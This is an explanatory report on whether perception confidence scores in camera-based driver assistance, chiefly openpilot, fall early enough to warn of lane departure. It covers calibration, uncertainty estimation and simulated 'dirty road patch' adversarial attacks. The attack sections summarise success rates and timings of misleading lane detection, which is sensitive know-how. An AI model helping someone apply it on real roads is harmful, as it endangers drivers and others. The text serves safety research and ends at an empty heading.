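# Confidence signals from perception models as early warnings of failure in driver assistance

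## How camera-based driver assistance steers, and what counts as failure

Many cars now on sale can steer along a marked lane and keep a set gap to the vehicle in front while the driver supervises. They find the lane mostly with a front camera and a neural network, a program trained on large numbers of road images to detect lane lines and other vehicles. For each line or vehicle it detects, the network also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1, which should be high when the detection is reliable and low when it is doubtful. If the score falls before the system fails, it could trigger a warning to the driver or make the car slow down automatically. Timing matters because a car at highway speed can leave its lane in about a second, and a driver usually takes longer than that to react.

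### Level 2 and the driver's duty

The industry classifies these systems on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), defined by the engineering body SAE International in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 2, "partial driving automation", covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver must supervise at all times. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) place current commercial driver assistance at this level. The typical setting, according to SAE Update (2022), is free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather.

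Level 2 systems usually combine adaptive cruise control, which sets the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, with automated lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

The driver is responsible for more than the experience of using such a car suggests. According to the chart in SAE Update, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and no hand steering. Under the glossary entry *level 2 driving automation*, the system provides sustained control of steering and speed within the conditions it was built for, and the driver completes "the object and event detection and response". The driver must therefore notice when something is wrong, including when the automation is wrong. A warning based on confidence would help a person who is already supposed to be watching, but the design of Level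 2 does not depend on it.

Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road safety agency NHTSA requires manufacturers and operators it has identified to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 systems.

### One camera frame, from image to steering wheel

Much of the research uses openpilot, a Level 2 system made by comma.ai. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes it as the only open-source production system of its kind and reports more than 10,000 active users, over 250 supported car models and more than 100 million miles driven. An owner connects comma.ai's hardware to the car, and openpilot overrides the factory cruise control. Researchers can read all its internal signals, including confidence scores, which they cannot do with Tesla's or General Motors' software.

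The most relevant version here is the one researchers studied around 2020 and 2021. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it processes each frame. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, so the software has 50 milliseconds to process each one. The network takes in an image of 512 by 256 pixels and 512 numbers carried over from its processing of the previous frame. Carrying these numbers over makes the output steadier, because lane lines hardly change shape in 50 milliseconds. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) points out that common research benchmarks do not match these conditions. One allows up to 200 milliseconds per frame, and another does not supply consecutive frames.

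For lane centering, the network outputs three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line, and a predicted path, its direct estimate of where the car should go. Each curve consists of 192 points at one-metre intervals ahead of the car. Each point has a position and an uncertainty value, and each curve has one confidence score, for a total of (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame. The network also estimates the position of the lead vehicle, the nearest one ahead in the lane, which adaptive cruise control needs.

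Next, the planner forms a desired path by fitting a smooth curve through each set of points and taking a weighted average of the lane lines and the predicted path, with the confidence scores among the weights. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the car aims for the middle of the lane when confidence in the lines is high and relies more on the predicted path when it is low. Suppose the predicted path runs half a metre to the left of the lane's centre. With illustrative weights of 0.9 on the lane centre and 0.1 on the path, the desired path shifts left by 5 centimetres. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it shifts by 35. The score therefore directly affects the steering in this design. A fall in confidence is harmless if the predicted path is still good, as it may be where the paint has worn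 away, but it makes the steering worse if the same disturbance has also distorted the path.

The controller then computes a steering angle from the desired path, the current speed and the current steering angle. It uses model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion a short time ahead and picks the steering that best follows the path within physical limits. The controller also runs once per frame.

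Actuation, the last stage, runs faster than the earlier ones, at 100 steps a second. On the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° per step, or 1.25° per camera frame. Even if one bad frame led the controller to demand a 90° turn, a car travelling at 45 mph would move sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived. A single wrong frame is therefore almost harmless, and it takes a run of them to cause trouble. The control loop can produce such a run because once the car begins to turn right, the camera points further right when it captures the next image.

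comma.ai has since replaced most of this design. Its release note *openpilot 0.11* dates the first models that made no reference to lane lines to 2021, and a learned planner took over from the hand-coded one in 2025. In version 0.11 the network still outputs lane lines, road edges and lead vehicles, but apart from a fallback for the lead vehicle the software uses them only for the display. The 2021 experiments thus describe a car whose lane confidence fed its steering. In the current version a lane score is at most a side signal, and whether it still falls when the steering is about to go wrong is something the older measurements cannot settle.

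### What makes perception go wrong

comma.ai's *Limitations* page lists the same ordinary causes of failure for lane centering and for the lane departure warning: heavy rain, mud on the camera, direct sunlight, tunnels, merging lanes, markings that are worn or cross each other, tar marks, shadows and road cracks. The existing warning may therefore miss a lane-centering error, because a condition that interferes with lane detection may disable both functions at once.

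People can also cause errors deliberately. An adversarial attack is a change to the input, often small, chosen to produce a large error in a neural network. Chen and colleagues list physical attacks that use stickers on road signs, the road surface or the camera lens, and patterns on the back of the vehicle ahead. Sato and colleagues recount how Tencent researchers got Tesla's Autopilot to follow fake lane lines made of white stickers, and their own attack used a dirty road patch, a printed pattern that looks like dirt to people but misleads lane detection. Jiao and colleagues make the usual assumption that attackers study a car of the same model, then change only what the victim's camera films and leave its software alone. Even if attacks are unlikely on real roads, they are useful in experiments because they produce large errors on demand, in scenes that look normal to a driver, so experimenters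 can measure how the confidence score responds and when.

### Measuring failure

"The car misbehaved" is too vague to time with a stopwatch. For steering, the usual measure is lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the vehicle and the path it should follow. Sato and colleagues derive the critical value from geometry. A car in the middle of its lane has the same free space on each side, namely half of what remains when its width C is taken from the lane width L:

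(L − C) / 2

They use common US lane widths, 3.6 m on a highway and 2.7 m on a local road, and the width of a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors, which is 2.13 m as implied by their figures. The car crosses the lane line when its deviation exceeds a threshold of (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m on a highway or (2.7 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.285 m on a local road. In the same team's simulations without an attack, the average maximum deviation was no more than 0.018 m, far below both thresholds.

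The thresholds are conventions that assume the car starts exactly in the centre of the lane and stays parallel to it. A real car that is already 20 cm to the left has only 0.535 m to spare on that side of a highway lane. The consequences of crossing a line also vary, from nothing on an empty road to a head-on collision on a two-lane one. Still, the thresholds give experimenters a fixed point at which to stop timing, and they show that the margin on a local road is less than 40% of the highway margin.

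For failure in the forward direction, Chen and colleagues use time to collision, the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap closes. In their simulated car, a forward collision warning sounds when that time drops below the driver's reaction time plus the time needed to brake to a stop. At 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² (a value chosen here for the example) takes 4 seconds, so with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds the warning would sound when the time to collision drops below 6.5 seconds. The rule is cautious because a car that brakes evenly to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed.

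But the calculation needs a correct distance. If the network misses the lead vehicle or places it too far away, the computed time is too long and the warning comes late or never. Chen and colleagues note that automatic emergency braking depends on the same network outputs in some car models and has its own sensors in others. A confidence score might catch errors that conventional warnings miss, because it could fall even while the estimated distance looks safe.

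### Three events, and the time between them

A steering failure begins with a perception error, when the detected lines or the predicted path no longer match the real lane. The next stage is the onset of deviation, when the car starts to move away from where it should be. Lane departure follows when lateral deviation reaches 0.735 m or 0.285 m. The sequence can stop early, since a brief perception error may pass before the steering has moved enough to matter. Chen and colleagues note that only some adversarial patches mislead the network and go on to cause unsafe driving.

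Lead time is the time from an alarm to the moment the vehicle's behaviour becomes unsafe. For steering, that moment is lane departure rather than the start of the drift, because a driver can still correct a car that has drifted 10 cm. The alarm may come before the perception error, if the confidence score reacts to something further up the road, or after it, if the score reacts slowly.

comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements: the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the vehicle must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. For steering, the page puts this limit at 1 m of lateral deviation after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation. One metre is more than either threshold, so a car that stays within its steering limits can still leave a highway lane less than a second after the steering starts to go wrong. Sato and colleagues allow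 an attentive driver 2.5 seconds to react, including 1.75 seconds to see and recognise the hazard. They chose the lowest of several official figures. If 2.5 seconds is even roughly right, 0.9 seconds seems too short to meet comma.ai's second requirement.

For the fastest failures, then, an alarm would have to sound about 1.6 seconds before perception fails to be in time for that driver. At 65 mph (29 m/s), the car travels roughly 46 m in that time. Such an early warning may be possible. Jiao and colleagues put the useful length of openpilot's desired path at about 100 m, which a car at 20 m/s takes five seconds, or 100 camera frames, to cover. A disturbance on the road surface may therefore affect the score well before it affects the steering. Slower drifts leave more time, and an automatic response can use a much shorter warning than a person can, since the software gets a new frame every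 50 milliseconds.

An early warning must also be reliable, meaning it precedes nearly all real failures, not just the easy ones. It must also rarely be a false alarm, which is hard to achieve because, at 20 frames a second, the network processes 72,000 frames in an hour of driving. Suppose a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system as it operates and raises an alarm when the output looks unreliable, wrongly flagged one frame in 10,000. If those frames occurred singly, the driver would hear about seven false alarms an hour, even though a real failure might not happen for months.

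## What a perception confidence score measures

How early a confidence score falls, and how often it falls for no good reason, depends on what it measures. "Confidence" can refer to the line scores or point uncertainties of openpilot's lane network, the scores of object detectors, or openpilot's prediction of how likely the driver is to take over. Any of these can stay high while another falls.

### Scores for lane lines

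The score for a whole line estimates the probability that the line exists. openpilot's network learned it with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, according to Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *WIP*. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and training adjusts the network to make it small. If p is the score and y the correct answer (1 for a line, 0 for no line), the loss is

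−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the network cannot distinguish ten training images, seven of which show a painted line and three only a tar seam. A score of 0.9 for all ten gives an average loss of 0.76. A score of 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the score towards the true share of lines among similar images, which is why people can read it as a probability. This argument applies only to images like those in the training set.

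A lane detector's classification confidence leaves out position, because its training labels record only whether a line is present. *GFSR* (2026), a paper on lane detectors that choose among candidate lines, notes that this confidence "primarily indicates lane existence". It corrects for this by multiplying the probability that a line exists by the expected quality of its placement, so a line with a probability of 0.95 and an expected placement quality of 0.6 scores 0.57. Without such a correction, a detector can give a score of 0.95 to a line half a metre from the real paint, which is a serious error for a car that steers by that line.

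openpilot handles position separately, through the uncertainty value of each point, which Liang and colleagues describe as a spread around a mean position. If a point has a mean of 1.8 m to the left and a standard deviation of 0.15 m, the real paint should lie within 15 cm of the predicted position about two thirds of the time, provided the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

That assumption fails on some roads. Where roadworks have left old and new markings 60 cm apart, a single average falls on the bare asphalt between them. To handle such ambiguity, the version of openpilot that Liang and colleagues studied used multiple hypotheses prediction, in which the network outputs several candidates instead of one average.

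### Scores for vehicles and pedestrians

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The class score estimates the probability that the box contains, say, a car. A box score estimates how well the box fits, usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and real boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Jiao and colleagues give YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, as an example of a network that expresses the confidence of its boxes this way. If the real box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, they share 6,400 pixels and together cover 9,600, so the intersection over union is 0.67. On the road the real box is unknown, so the network has to predict the overlap too, and that prediction can be wrong.

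A detector's final score often combines confidence about what an object is with confidence about where it is. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes detection confidence as entangled with the quality of the box and with the imbalance between objects and background. A falling score can therefore reflect doubt about either the object's identity or its position. For braking, placing a van too far away is a much more serious error than labeling it a truck.

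The scores in a detector's output also cover only the objects it reports. Detectors produce many weak candidates, and the software discards those below a threshold. If a pedestrian's only candidate scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the output contains neither the pedestrian nor the low score.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match the observed share of its outputs that are correct. If a network scores 100 lane lines at 0.9 and 90 of them are real, the score is well calibrated. If only 70 are real, the network is overconfident by 0.2.

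To sum this up for a whole test set, researchers use expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the observed share of correct predictions. Then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the form that *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses for a yes-or-no driving prediction, this is

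ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − frequency|

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of predictions in a bin and N the total. Suppose the test set also holds 300 lines with an average score of 0.95, of which 92% are real, and 100 lines with an average score of 0.55, of which 60% are real. The error is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.068. That looks respectable, yet it conceals the bin in which nearly a third of the lines do not exist. The absolute value also conceals direction, since the network was too cautious in the last bin and overconfident in the other two.

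Checking an object detector's confidence scores requires a definition of a correct detection. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which covers 3D object detection, uses two measures. One compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct, and the other also accounts for how accurately each box is placed. A detector can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A score can have a low calibration error and still be useless as a warning, because a warning needs scores that differ between good and bad outputs. If 70% of the lines a network detects in a test are real and it gives every line a score of 0.7, its calibration error is zero, but the score can't distinguish real lines from false ones. *Invascal* (2026), a study of networks that label the points in laser scans of a street, therefore tests the class probabilities separately from whether the uncertainty indicates failure.

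Calibration error does not account for missed objects. If a detector reports ten pedestrians on a street with 50, each with a score of 0.9, and is right about nine, its calibration error is zero even though it has missed 41 people.

### Calibration of driving networks in bad weather

Recent tests suggest that this is a practical problem. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without adaptation, on images of fog, rain, snow and night. Detection accuracy fell by as much as 62.90%, with the worst result at night. The YOLO detectors had the smallest calibration error of the five. DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept on average only 69% of its clear-weather accuracy.

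Different cameras and roads may account for part of the drop, because the clear images come from one dataset and the bad-weather images from another. The accuracy figure is also an average over four classes of object, and the night set contains only 22 trucks and 57 buses, too few to support two decimal places. Still, these detectors had never trained on bad weather, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

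*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two earlier attempts to repair confidence scores. In work by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted a detector's scores after training and improved its calibration in fog, but the fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate. Both groups set their thresholds on data that resembled the training images, so neither can guarantee a particular rate of misses in new conditions.

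The best-known adjustment is temperature scaling. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* describes it as a simple remedy for the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in deep networks. A network first computes a raw number z, called a logit, then converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A score of 0.9 corresponds to z = 2.20 and a score of 0.7 to z = 0.85. Dividing every logit by 2.59 turns 0.9 into 0.7, the correct value for the 100 lane lines above, and turns 0.99 into 0.85.

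Temperature scaling calibrates the scores but offers limited help for early warning, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order. A false line that outscored a real one before scaling still does afterward, so the new scores add no information about which lines are wrong. If the alarm threshold is scaled to match, the alarm sounds on exactly the same frames.

The proper meaning does matter when software takes the score literally. A car on the road has no correct answers to check its output against. One of the simplest methods in *LanePerf* (2025), a paper on estimating how well a lane detector performs, averages the detector's confidence over all the lines it outputs. For the 100 lines scored at 0.9, this method would estimate that 90% are correct, when 70% actually are.

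### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A lane line can be hard to place because rain blurs it, or because the training images included few similar roads. Jiao and colleagues call the first data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty, and they estimate both for every point on a line. They went beyond openpilot's line score because it can indicate trouble without measuring the size of the error. Uncertainty in metres can be compared directly with the space left in the lane.

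Nobody labels training images with the correct data uncertainty. The network learns it from its own errors, through a loss called the negative log-likelihood. For a predicted position μ, a true position y and a predicted standard deviation σ, it is

(ln σ²) / 2 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term shrinks as σ grows, so a large σ reduces the penalty for a large error. The first term grows with σ, which keeps the network from outputting a large σ everywhere. For example, the network might place a point on the left lane line, 40 m ahead, at 1.80 m to the left of the car's centre line when it is really at 1.95 m. The loss is 1.50 with σ = 0.05 m, −1.40 with σ = 0.15 m, and −1.08 with σ = 0.30 m. It is lowest when σ equals the actual error of 0.15 m. Over many similar points, σ settles near their typical error.

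For model uncertainty, Jiao and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal connections, and repeating the calculation with a new selection each time gives a slightly different position on every pass. The variance of these positions over T passes is the estimate:

(1 / T) × Σ (μₜ − μ̄)²

Here μₜ is the position from pass t and μ̄ the average of all passes. Suppose five passes put the point at 1.70, 1.85, 1.80, 1.95 and 1.70 m. Their average is 1.80 m, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.045, so the model variance is 0.045 / 5 = 0.009 m². The data variance is 0.15² = 0.0225 m². Jiao and colleagues add the two:

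total variance = model variance + data variance = 0.0315 m²

The square root gives a total standard deviation of 0.18 m. Adding the two standard deviations directly would give 0.24 m, which is too high because independent errors partly cancel. The line should therefore lie between 1.62 and 1.98 m to the left, a range that includes its true position of 1.95 m. An uncertainty of 0.18 m is about a quarter of the 0.735 m margin on a highway, but more than 60% of the 0.285 m margin on a local road.

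In the experiments, the two kinds of uncertainty were mostly similar in size, and both grew with distance along the line even in ordinary driving. So an alarm with a fixed threshold in metres would sound constantly for the far end of the line. Either the threshold must rise with distance or the monitor must check only the nearer points.

Jiao and colleagues write that they activate dropout only when the network is running, whereas the usual theory behind the method assumes dropout during training as well. If they trained the network without it, the spread between passes is still a rough sign of instability, but there is less reason to treat it as a true variance.

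### The cost of a second opinion

An alternative to Monte Carlo dropout is the deep ensemble, a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same task and run side by side. Model uncertainty is high where their outputs differ. Object detectors need an extra rule, because one network may find an object that another misses. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) counts a missing box as a confidence of 0. If three of five networks detect a pedestrian with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the combined score is 2.4 / 5 = 0.48. Averaging only the three detections would give 0.8 and hide the disagreement. The rule comes from work on microscope images but does not depend on them. It also partly compensates for missed objects, since a pedestrian whom one network misses can still appear in the output with a low score.

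Both methods multiply the computation for each camera frame. openpilot has 50 milliseconds per frame, so if the passes run one after another, each has only a fraction of that time.

| Method | Passes per frame | Networks in memory | Longest time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 1 | 50 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 10 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes | 20 | 1 | 2.5 ms |

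These are upper limits, since planning and control also need part of the 50 milliseconds. A graphics processor can handle several passes at once, which eases the limits. Jiao and colleagues set the dropout rate at 0.2 and the number of passes at 20, and report a speed of about 20 frames a second, which is just fast enough for openpilot. Fewer passes would save time but make the estimate noisier, because with only five, a single odd result can dominate the variance.

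Single-pass methods try to produce a better confidence score while running the network only once. *Calibrated and Efficient Sampling-Free Confidence Estimation for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) treats the logit of each class as a bell curve instead of a single number, and confidence falls where the curves of two classes overlap. The method outperformed temperature scaling, but the best calibration came from combining the method with an estimate of model uncertainty. A single pass captures noise in the data with fairly little computation, but running the network more than once still seems to help identify what it has not learned.

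### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Training does not guarantee that the score will fall when the camera films something unlike the training images. The loss depends only on the scores for training images, so the score for any other image is whatever the fitted formula gives.

A perception network can give an unfamiliar input a higher score than anything it was trained on. Suppose a network with a single input computes the logit for "lane line" as z = 4(x − 1), where x is the contrast between a stripe and the road around it, and all its training images had x between 0 and 2. The score is 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. If low sun on a wet tar seam produces a contrast of 5, the logit is 16 and the score is 0.9999999. The seam scores higher than any real lane line in the training images because the formula depends only on contrast, not on how close that contrast is to those in the training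 images.

Many real networks consist of units that output either zero or a straight-line function of their input. Far from the training data, the logit of such a network also follows a straight line as the input moves further away. Unless that line is flat, the score ends up close to 0 or 1. A high score is therefore no evidence that a scene is familiar. The argument does not prove that every strange image gets a high score, because camera pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so an image can only be so far from the training data.

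Ensembles and dropout help only if their members extrapolate differently. Even then, converting logits to probabilities can hide the disagreement. At a contrast of 5, three versions of the toy network with slopes of 3, 4 and 5 produce logits of 12, 16 and 20, but all three scores exceed 0.9999 and their variance is almost zero. Position estimates do not go through this conversion, so the predicted points of a lane line in the same scene could still differ by many centimetres from pass to pass. This is a good reason to monitor the point uncertainties as well as the score for the line.

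The data uncertainty offers limited protection because the same network produces it and the line score, and learns both from the same images. On an unfamiliar road, the uncertainty can be too low for the same reason that the line score can be too high.

### Confidence from predicted takeovers

openpilot has another kind of confidence, which has no direct connection with paint on the road. Its driving model predicts the probability that the driver will disengage the system, and openpilot derives its driving confidence from these predictions. On comma.ai's comma four device, a ball on the screen rises and turns green as this confidence goes up.

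A prediction of driver takeovers suits openpilot's current design better than a lane score does, because openpilot no longer steers by lane lines. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an independent study of the software, describes how version 0.10 split the driving model into a vision network and a second network, which takes 1,024 numbers from the first and computes where to drive. The detected lane lines can therefore be perfect while the planned path is wrong. A takeover prediction also covers the path and the speed, and the model makes it for five time horizons.

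Driving confidence, which predicts whether the driver will take over, measures something closer to the driver's expected comfort than to the accuracy of perception. A lane score is right if the line exists, but a disengagement prediction is right if the driver takes over. Drivers take over for many reasons, such as an exit, an impatient driver behind them or habit. They also fail to take over when they notice nothing wrong, so an error that looks normal to people, such as the one a dirty road patch causes, would leave few takeovers for a network to learn from.

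Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *BATON*. Their dataset holds 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 people, recorded with comma.ai devices. The researchers could recover openpilot's predictions from the original logs for 26 routes. Five of those routes were in the test set, and they included 30 takeovers in total. The task was to predict whether the driver would take over within the next three seconds. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and was 0.122 here for a random one. openpilot scored 0.293, and a fairly simple statistical model using signals from the car scored 0.771 on the same data.

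The comparison puts openpilot at a disadvantage because the statistical model also received the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so it could recognise a takeover that had already begun. When Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs on the full test set and ended each recording at least a second before the driver's first move, the score of the same type of model fell from 0.479 to 0.056, where chance was 0.035. Only three of the takeovers with openpilot predictions were suitable for this stricter test, too few to tell whether openpilot's driving confidence falls before the driver acts or only once the driver is reaching for the controls.

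## Lane confidence under a road-patch attack

In a short 2021 workshop paper, Liang and colleagues drove openpilot over a dirty road patch in a simulator. Both lane-line confidence scores dropped while the car was still going straight, which is the clearest measurement of lane confidence falling before a steering failure. But openpilot's planner also used those scores to decide where to steer, so the drop may have helped push the car off course.

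### What the patch does to a car

Sato and colleagues first tried the attack on recorded driving. They took 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each one twice, once to the left and once to the right. In each of the 80 scenarios, a motion model calculated where openpilot's steering would take the car, and the software redrew the following camera frames from the new position. An attack succeeded if the car crossed the lane line within 2.5 seconds.

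Every patch came in three versions, from faint to conspicuous. The faintest succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. The other two succeeded every time, in an average of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. These averages combine highway and local roads and may not describe either well, because a car has to drift more than two and a half times as far to leave a highway lane as a local one.

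Weaker patches work more slowly. In a follow-up paper on the attack's practicality and visibility, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) covered only part of the patch area and measured the effect:

| Share of the area covered | Success rate | Average time to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 53% | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 40% | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

The time left nearly doubles between the first row and the last, which helps any warning system, but the attacks most likely to succeed leave the least time.

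Sato and colleagues had no private test track and could not safely drive a real car over a full-size patch on a public road, so they tested parts of the system separately. To test the camera, they printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's own camera device at them. The detected lines bent to the left, and the software's steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the attack was meant to produce. Without the patch, the command was 0.9° to the right. With the patch, it stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting levels, from sunset to an overcast midday.

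In the car test, the researchers fed lane-detection output from a simulation into openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry traveling at about 28 mph, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Toyota's forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged. openpilot's lane departure warning never sounded, because it uses lane lines from the network whose output the attack distorts.

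The lack of a lane departure warning is a good reason to look at confidence. The warning system compares the car's position with the detected lines, so if those lines bend along with the car, the car seems to be in its lane. The confidence score comes from the same network but is a separate output, so it can fall while the positions still look plausible. We cannot tell from the Camry trials whether it would have fallen, because the network's output came from a simulation and not from camera images of a patch.

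Filtering the image before it reaches the network did not stop the attack either. Sato and colleagues tried five standard filters, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that did not impair ordinary driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Both scores fall before the car moves

Liang and colleagues connected openpilot to LGSVL, a driving simulator. At each step the simulator supplied a camera frame and the state of the car, openpilot returned a steering command, and the simulator moved the car accordingly. Sato and colleagues had used the same simulator to show that the attack works in a closed loop. In their 360 runs from varied starting positions, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

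In Liang and colleagues' runs, the patch began 40, 80 or 120 m along the road. It made the car move more than 1 m sideways, far enough to enter the opposite lane, and the car steered back once it had passed the patch. The researchers then limited the share of the patch's pixels that could differ from plain road. The car still left its lane when 50% or 30% of the pixels were altered, but at 10% it stayed in the lane and drove less steadily.

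On the clean road, the scores for the left and right lines stayed nearly level. On the attacked road, both dropped sharply about 30 m along the road, as the car approached the patch and before it had begun to deviate. Jiao and colleagues, largely the same team, show what appears to be the same recording and put the start of the patch at around 40 m and its length at 96 m.

Liang and colleagues do not give the car's speed. Jiao and colleagues used 20 m/s in the same simulator. At that speed, a car covers the 10 metres between the drop in confidence and the patch in half a second, or ten camera frames. The full lead time is longer because the car still has to drift out of its lane after it reaches the patch.

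Liang and colleagues infer from the order of events that "the impact of adversarial attack comes earlier than when the driver can perceive". No driver took part in the experiment, and the inference is based on the car's path. The car had not yet moved sideways when the scores fell, so a driver would have had no movement to notice. But a driver could have seen the patch itself from much further away, well before then.

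Most people would not take over when they saw the patch, according to a survey of 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk by Sato, Shen and colleagues. Participants imagined they were driving with lane centering switched on. They looked at still images of the road from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and decided for each image whether to take over. Even with the most conspicuous patch, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the attack took effect. With the two fainter patches, fewer than 15% chose to take over 2.5 seconds or more before the car would leave its lane, about the same share as for a patch with no dirt on it.

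The survey could understate or overstate how often drivers would take over. The researchers accepted only people who were willing to let the system drive on the unaltered road, which excluded the most cautious drivers. Still images also leave out the feel of the steering wheel. But asking about every picture makes people study the road more closely than they would on an ordinary drive, and the researchers expect lower takeover rates in practice. The survey is decent evidence that most people would not recognise the patch as a hazard. It doesn't show how soon they would notice the car starting to pull to one side, because it used still images.

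### Why the drop came so late

In Sato and colleagues' simulations, the patch was visible from 100 m away, so the camera had it in view long before the confidence scores dropped. In the run with the patch at 40 m, the scores did not drop for the first 30 m, which left only 10 m before the patch.

Perspective probably explains part of this. Assuming the camera is 1.2 m above the road, a 96 m patch takes up 1.2° of its vertical view when the patch begins 40 m ahead, and 6.2°, about five times as much, when it begins 10 m ahead. From far away, the patch is a thin grey strip near the horizon, with plenty of clean lane line visible between it and the car.

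The attack also works only at close range. Sato, Shen and colleagues report that, in the scenarios from recorded driving, it began to take effect when the patch was about 7 m ahead of the car. The drop at 10 m is therefore close to where the network starts to go wrong. One of Liang and colleagues' plots supports this, showing that in a single frame during the approach, the network's left line, right line and predicted path already lean to the left.

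The scores therefore probably fell at about the same time as the perception error appeared, rather than before it, and the warning time came from the car's slow response. The steering can turn only slightly per camera frame, and a car needs more time to move sideways once its wheels have turned. If this is right, a car with quicker steering would get less warning from the same score.

The drop is also odd because the attack leaves the painted lines fully visible, and people looking at the road can see exactly where the lane is. A score that estimates whether a line exists should have stayed near 1. The network's training gave it no particular reason to lower the score for a misplaced line, although one could defend the low score because no line exists where the network placed it. The drop happens to be useful for an alarm, but a different network with the same kind of training might misplace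 the lines just as badly and keep its scores high.

### How the falling score affects the steering

When confidence is low, the planner relies more on the predicted path, which helps only if that path is still good. On the attacked road, the patch had bent the predicted path as well. Liang and colleagues note that a car following that path alone would have driven into the opposite lane, and the planner relied on it more as the scores dropped.

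How much harm this does depends on which is more distorted, the lines or the path. Suppose that at some point ahead the patch shifts the centre of the detected lane 0.4 m to the left and the predicted path 0.8 m to the left. With weights of 0.9 on the lane centre and 0.1 on the path, the planner aims

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44 m

to the left. After the scores fall, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it aims

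0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 m

to the left. In this example the loss of confidence makes the error about half as large again, but most of the error was there already. If the path had bent less than the lines, the same loss of confidence would have made the steering better.

To measure how much the weighting contributes to the failure, one could run the attack again with the weights held at their normal values and compare the two trajectories. Liang and colleagues report no such run, so their claim that the weighting contributes is plausible but unmeasured.

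A patch can move a car just by bending the detected lane lines. In the *Supplementary Materials* to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen connected four research lane detectors to openpilot's steering controller. These detectors do not predict a path, so the car aimed for the middle of the two detected lines, with no confidence weighting. Patches designed for these detectors still raised the average lateral deviation from 0.13–0.20 m to 0.52–0.71 m. The detectors are different networks from openpilot's, so the result does not settle how much the weighting matters in openpilot.

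The same document describes openpilot's own target as a plain average of the predicted path and the lane centre, which would mean that confidence has no effect on the steering. This description is more likely a simplification, because Liang and colleagues found the weighting by reading the planner's code.

The scores also affect later scores through the car's movement, in a slower feedback loop. Lower scores shift the target, the steering follows, and the camera then films the patch from a new position. The network computes the next scores from that image and from numbers carried over from the previous frame. Jiao and colleagues observe that the drop in confidence is consistent with the lateral deviation along the road. Once the car is drifting, though, a low score could reflect the patch, the car's unusual position in the lane, or both, so only the part of the drop that comes before the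 drift is clean evidence for an early warning.

### What the experiment leaves untested

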